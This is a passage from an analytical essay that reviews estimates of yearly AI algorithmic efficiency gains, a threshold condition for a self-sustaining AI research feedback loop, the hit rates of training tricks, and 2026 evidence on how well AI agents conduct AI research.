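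The standard model also comes from the study of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it holds when the workforce grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, but experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill recommend randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and testing how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones.

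A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worries that readers will mistake its rough guesses for evidence because they are presented formally.

### Yearly gains of 3 to 60 times

Forecasts of software progress often start from how much the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects the main estimates. One comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by Epoch researchers and others that puts many tests on one scale. Another comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who studied models released from 2023 to 2025.

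| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, alternative fit | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher's overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's personal guess in 2026, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Over two years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 9, and a 20-fold yearly gain multiplies it by 400. The estimates are uncertain partly because few developers disclose their training compute. Some calculations also use so few models that the results are absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold gain monthly for a year gives a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million.

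MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60× per year for catch-up progress, which means matching the ability of earlier models. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, so a high rate of catch-up progress is weak evidence that AI researchers could quickly find gains at the frontier.

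These figures combine the effects of better data, better algorithms and a few old changes that help more at larger scale, so none of them is a count of remaining tricks. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he looked into these causes, because gains that depend on growing compute would stop growing when the compute did. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year of automating AI research at about 15 percent.

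### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gain per point of ability × points of ability per unit of efficiency > 1

The first number is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both grow roughly threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1. The researchers measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that it rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under this model, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research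 about 15 percent more productive.

The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering work. Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

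That conclusion depends on the yearly efficiency gain they chose. If research effort still triples each year but efficiency grows sixfold, the threshold falls from 15 to 9.4 percent per point, close to the engineers' figure. With Ho's guess of tenfold growth, it falls to 7.3 percent, and the engineers' figure would be high enough. If the engineers were only twice as productive, their figure would be about 4 percent per point, below all three thresholds.

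The condition is much harder to meet through training recipes alone. Patel and Han found that better recipes made training only about 24 percent more efficient a year. If effort on recipes also tripled each year, the return to research would be about 0.2, and each point of ability would have to raise productivity by nearly 80 percent.

### What a low hit rate changes

A low hit rate slows progress but doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. Suppose that in Eth and Davidson's accelerating example only one paper in ten contains a real gain, so every doubling takes ten times as many papers. The first three doublings then take 20, 15 and 11 months, and the whole series takes 80 months instead of 8. Each doubling is still shorter than the last, and r is still 1.71.

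A falling hit rate can prevent acceleration. If the hit rate drops by a third with every doubling, the number of papers needed grows by a factor of 1.5 / (2/3) = 2.25 instead of 1.5. That lowers r to about 0.85, so progress slows down.

Historical estimates of r already include much of this effect, because they compare gains with a measure of overall research effort, including failed work. Lowering such an estimate because most tricks fail counts the failures twice. There would be a reason to lower it if the share of tricks that work were about to fall faster than before, but the existing comparisons of tricks differ too much from one another to show a trend.

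The hit rate matters more if compute limits the number of tests. A laboratory that has enough compute for 190 full tests a year would find about 56 useful tricks at a rate of 1 in 3.4, but only 10 at a rate of 1 in 19. Hiring more AI researchers wouldn't increase the number of tests, though they might choose better ideas. If the rate is 1 in 19, better choices could increase the number of useful tricks found with the same compute by at most a factor of 19.

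Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failures. If failed ideas took as much compute as successful ones, a hit rate of 1 in 19 would multiply the compute behind each innovation by 19, which equals about three years of growth on his trend. A limit on all of a laboratory's experiments would therefore prevent more discoveries than his successful papers alone would indicate. The true multiple is probably smaller, because researchers can drop many bad ideas after a short run.

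Cunningham and colleagues do not include a separate term for the hit rate. A constant rate does not affect their threshold, which depends on how fast research effort and efficiency grow. A falling rate would lower the return to research. If that return were 0.5 instead of 1, the required productivity increase would double to 31 percent per point.

### Whether small tests predict large gains

Automated agents can run many small experiments, but those experiments reduce the compute needed to find a useful trick only if the results carry over to large models. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ideas would help a large model, that a small test takes 1 percent of the compute of a large one, and that a laboratory runs a large test on every idea that passes the small one.

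| Small test | Ideas that pass | Useful ideas among them | Large tests' worth of compute per useful idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Passes 80% of useful ideas and 10% of useless ones | 135 | 40 | 3.6 |
| Passes 10% of both | 100 | 5 | 22 |

If the small tests took no compute, the last two figures would fall only to 3.4 and 20. An uninformative small test therefore saves no compute even if running it takes none, and when the small test is informative, most of the compute already goes into the large tests.

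Eth and Davidson are optimistic about such tests because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is good evidence that researchers can predict how one design will scale, but it is harder to predict a trick's advantage, which is a small difference between two designs. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

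Fixed compute might also leave fewer gains to find. Eth and Davidson note that each increase in hardware may have opened up a new set of easy improvements that nobody had looked for at that scale. To show how compute could limit the value of better algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals

min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 makes ability ten times as great, but any further improvement does nothing until T grows. They add that researchers may have found mainly tricks that suit large models because their compute kept growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for tricks that work at a fixed size.

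### How well AI agents do research in 2026

AI already seems to be doing much of the work of AI research, judging by the laboratories' figures. As Cunningham and colleagues report, Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. These figures are self-reported, and lines of code and compute use measure activity rather than how many useful ideas the companies found.

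Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the quality of research done by AI agents. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a major conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, processors for experiments and $3,000 in model credits to answer each question and write a paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

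The agents often gave up on good ideas too early. They started with hypotheses similar to the original researchers', then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both ended with more than half of their credits unspent. In a search for training tricks, the same habit would lead agents to find fewer tricks that work, because a small, noisy test can easily miss a modest gain. It would also waste the main advantage of cheap trials, that the agent can repeat them.

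Two questions are too few for a general conclusion, and the reviewers had their own preferred methods and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues did repeat one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But neither question was about making training faster, where an agent can measure its success directly and so needs less judgment about what counts as a good result.

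Even on that kind of task, agents may run out of easy gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents sped up NanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human contributors kept producing gains for longer. But METR's result comes from a single run, and in Prime Intellect's later tests on the speedrun's optimizer track, Claude Fable 5 was still finding improvements after more than a week.

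Agents that are good at only some parts of the work would also produce a limited speedup. If they can optimize only half of the computation in a training run, even a thousandfold improvement in that half would make the whole run only about twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while agents improve the parts they are good at, then slows when the other parts become the bottleneck.
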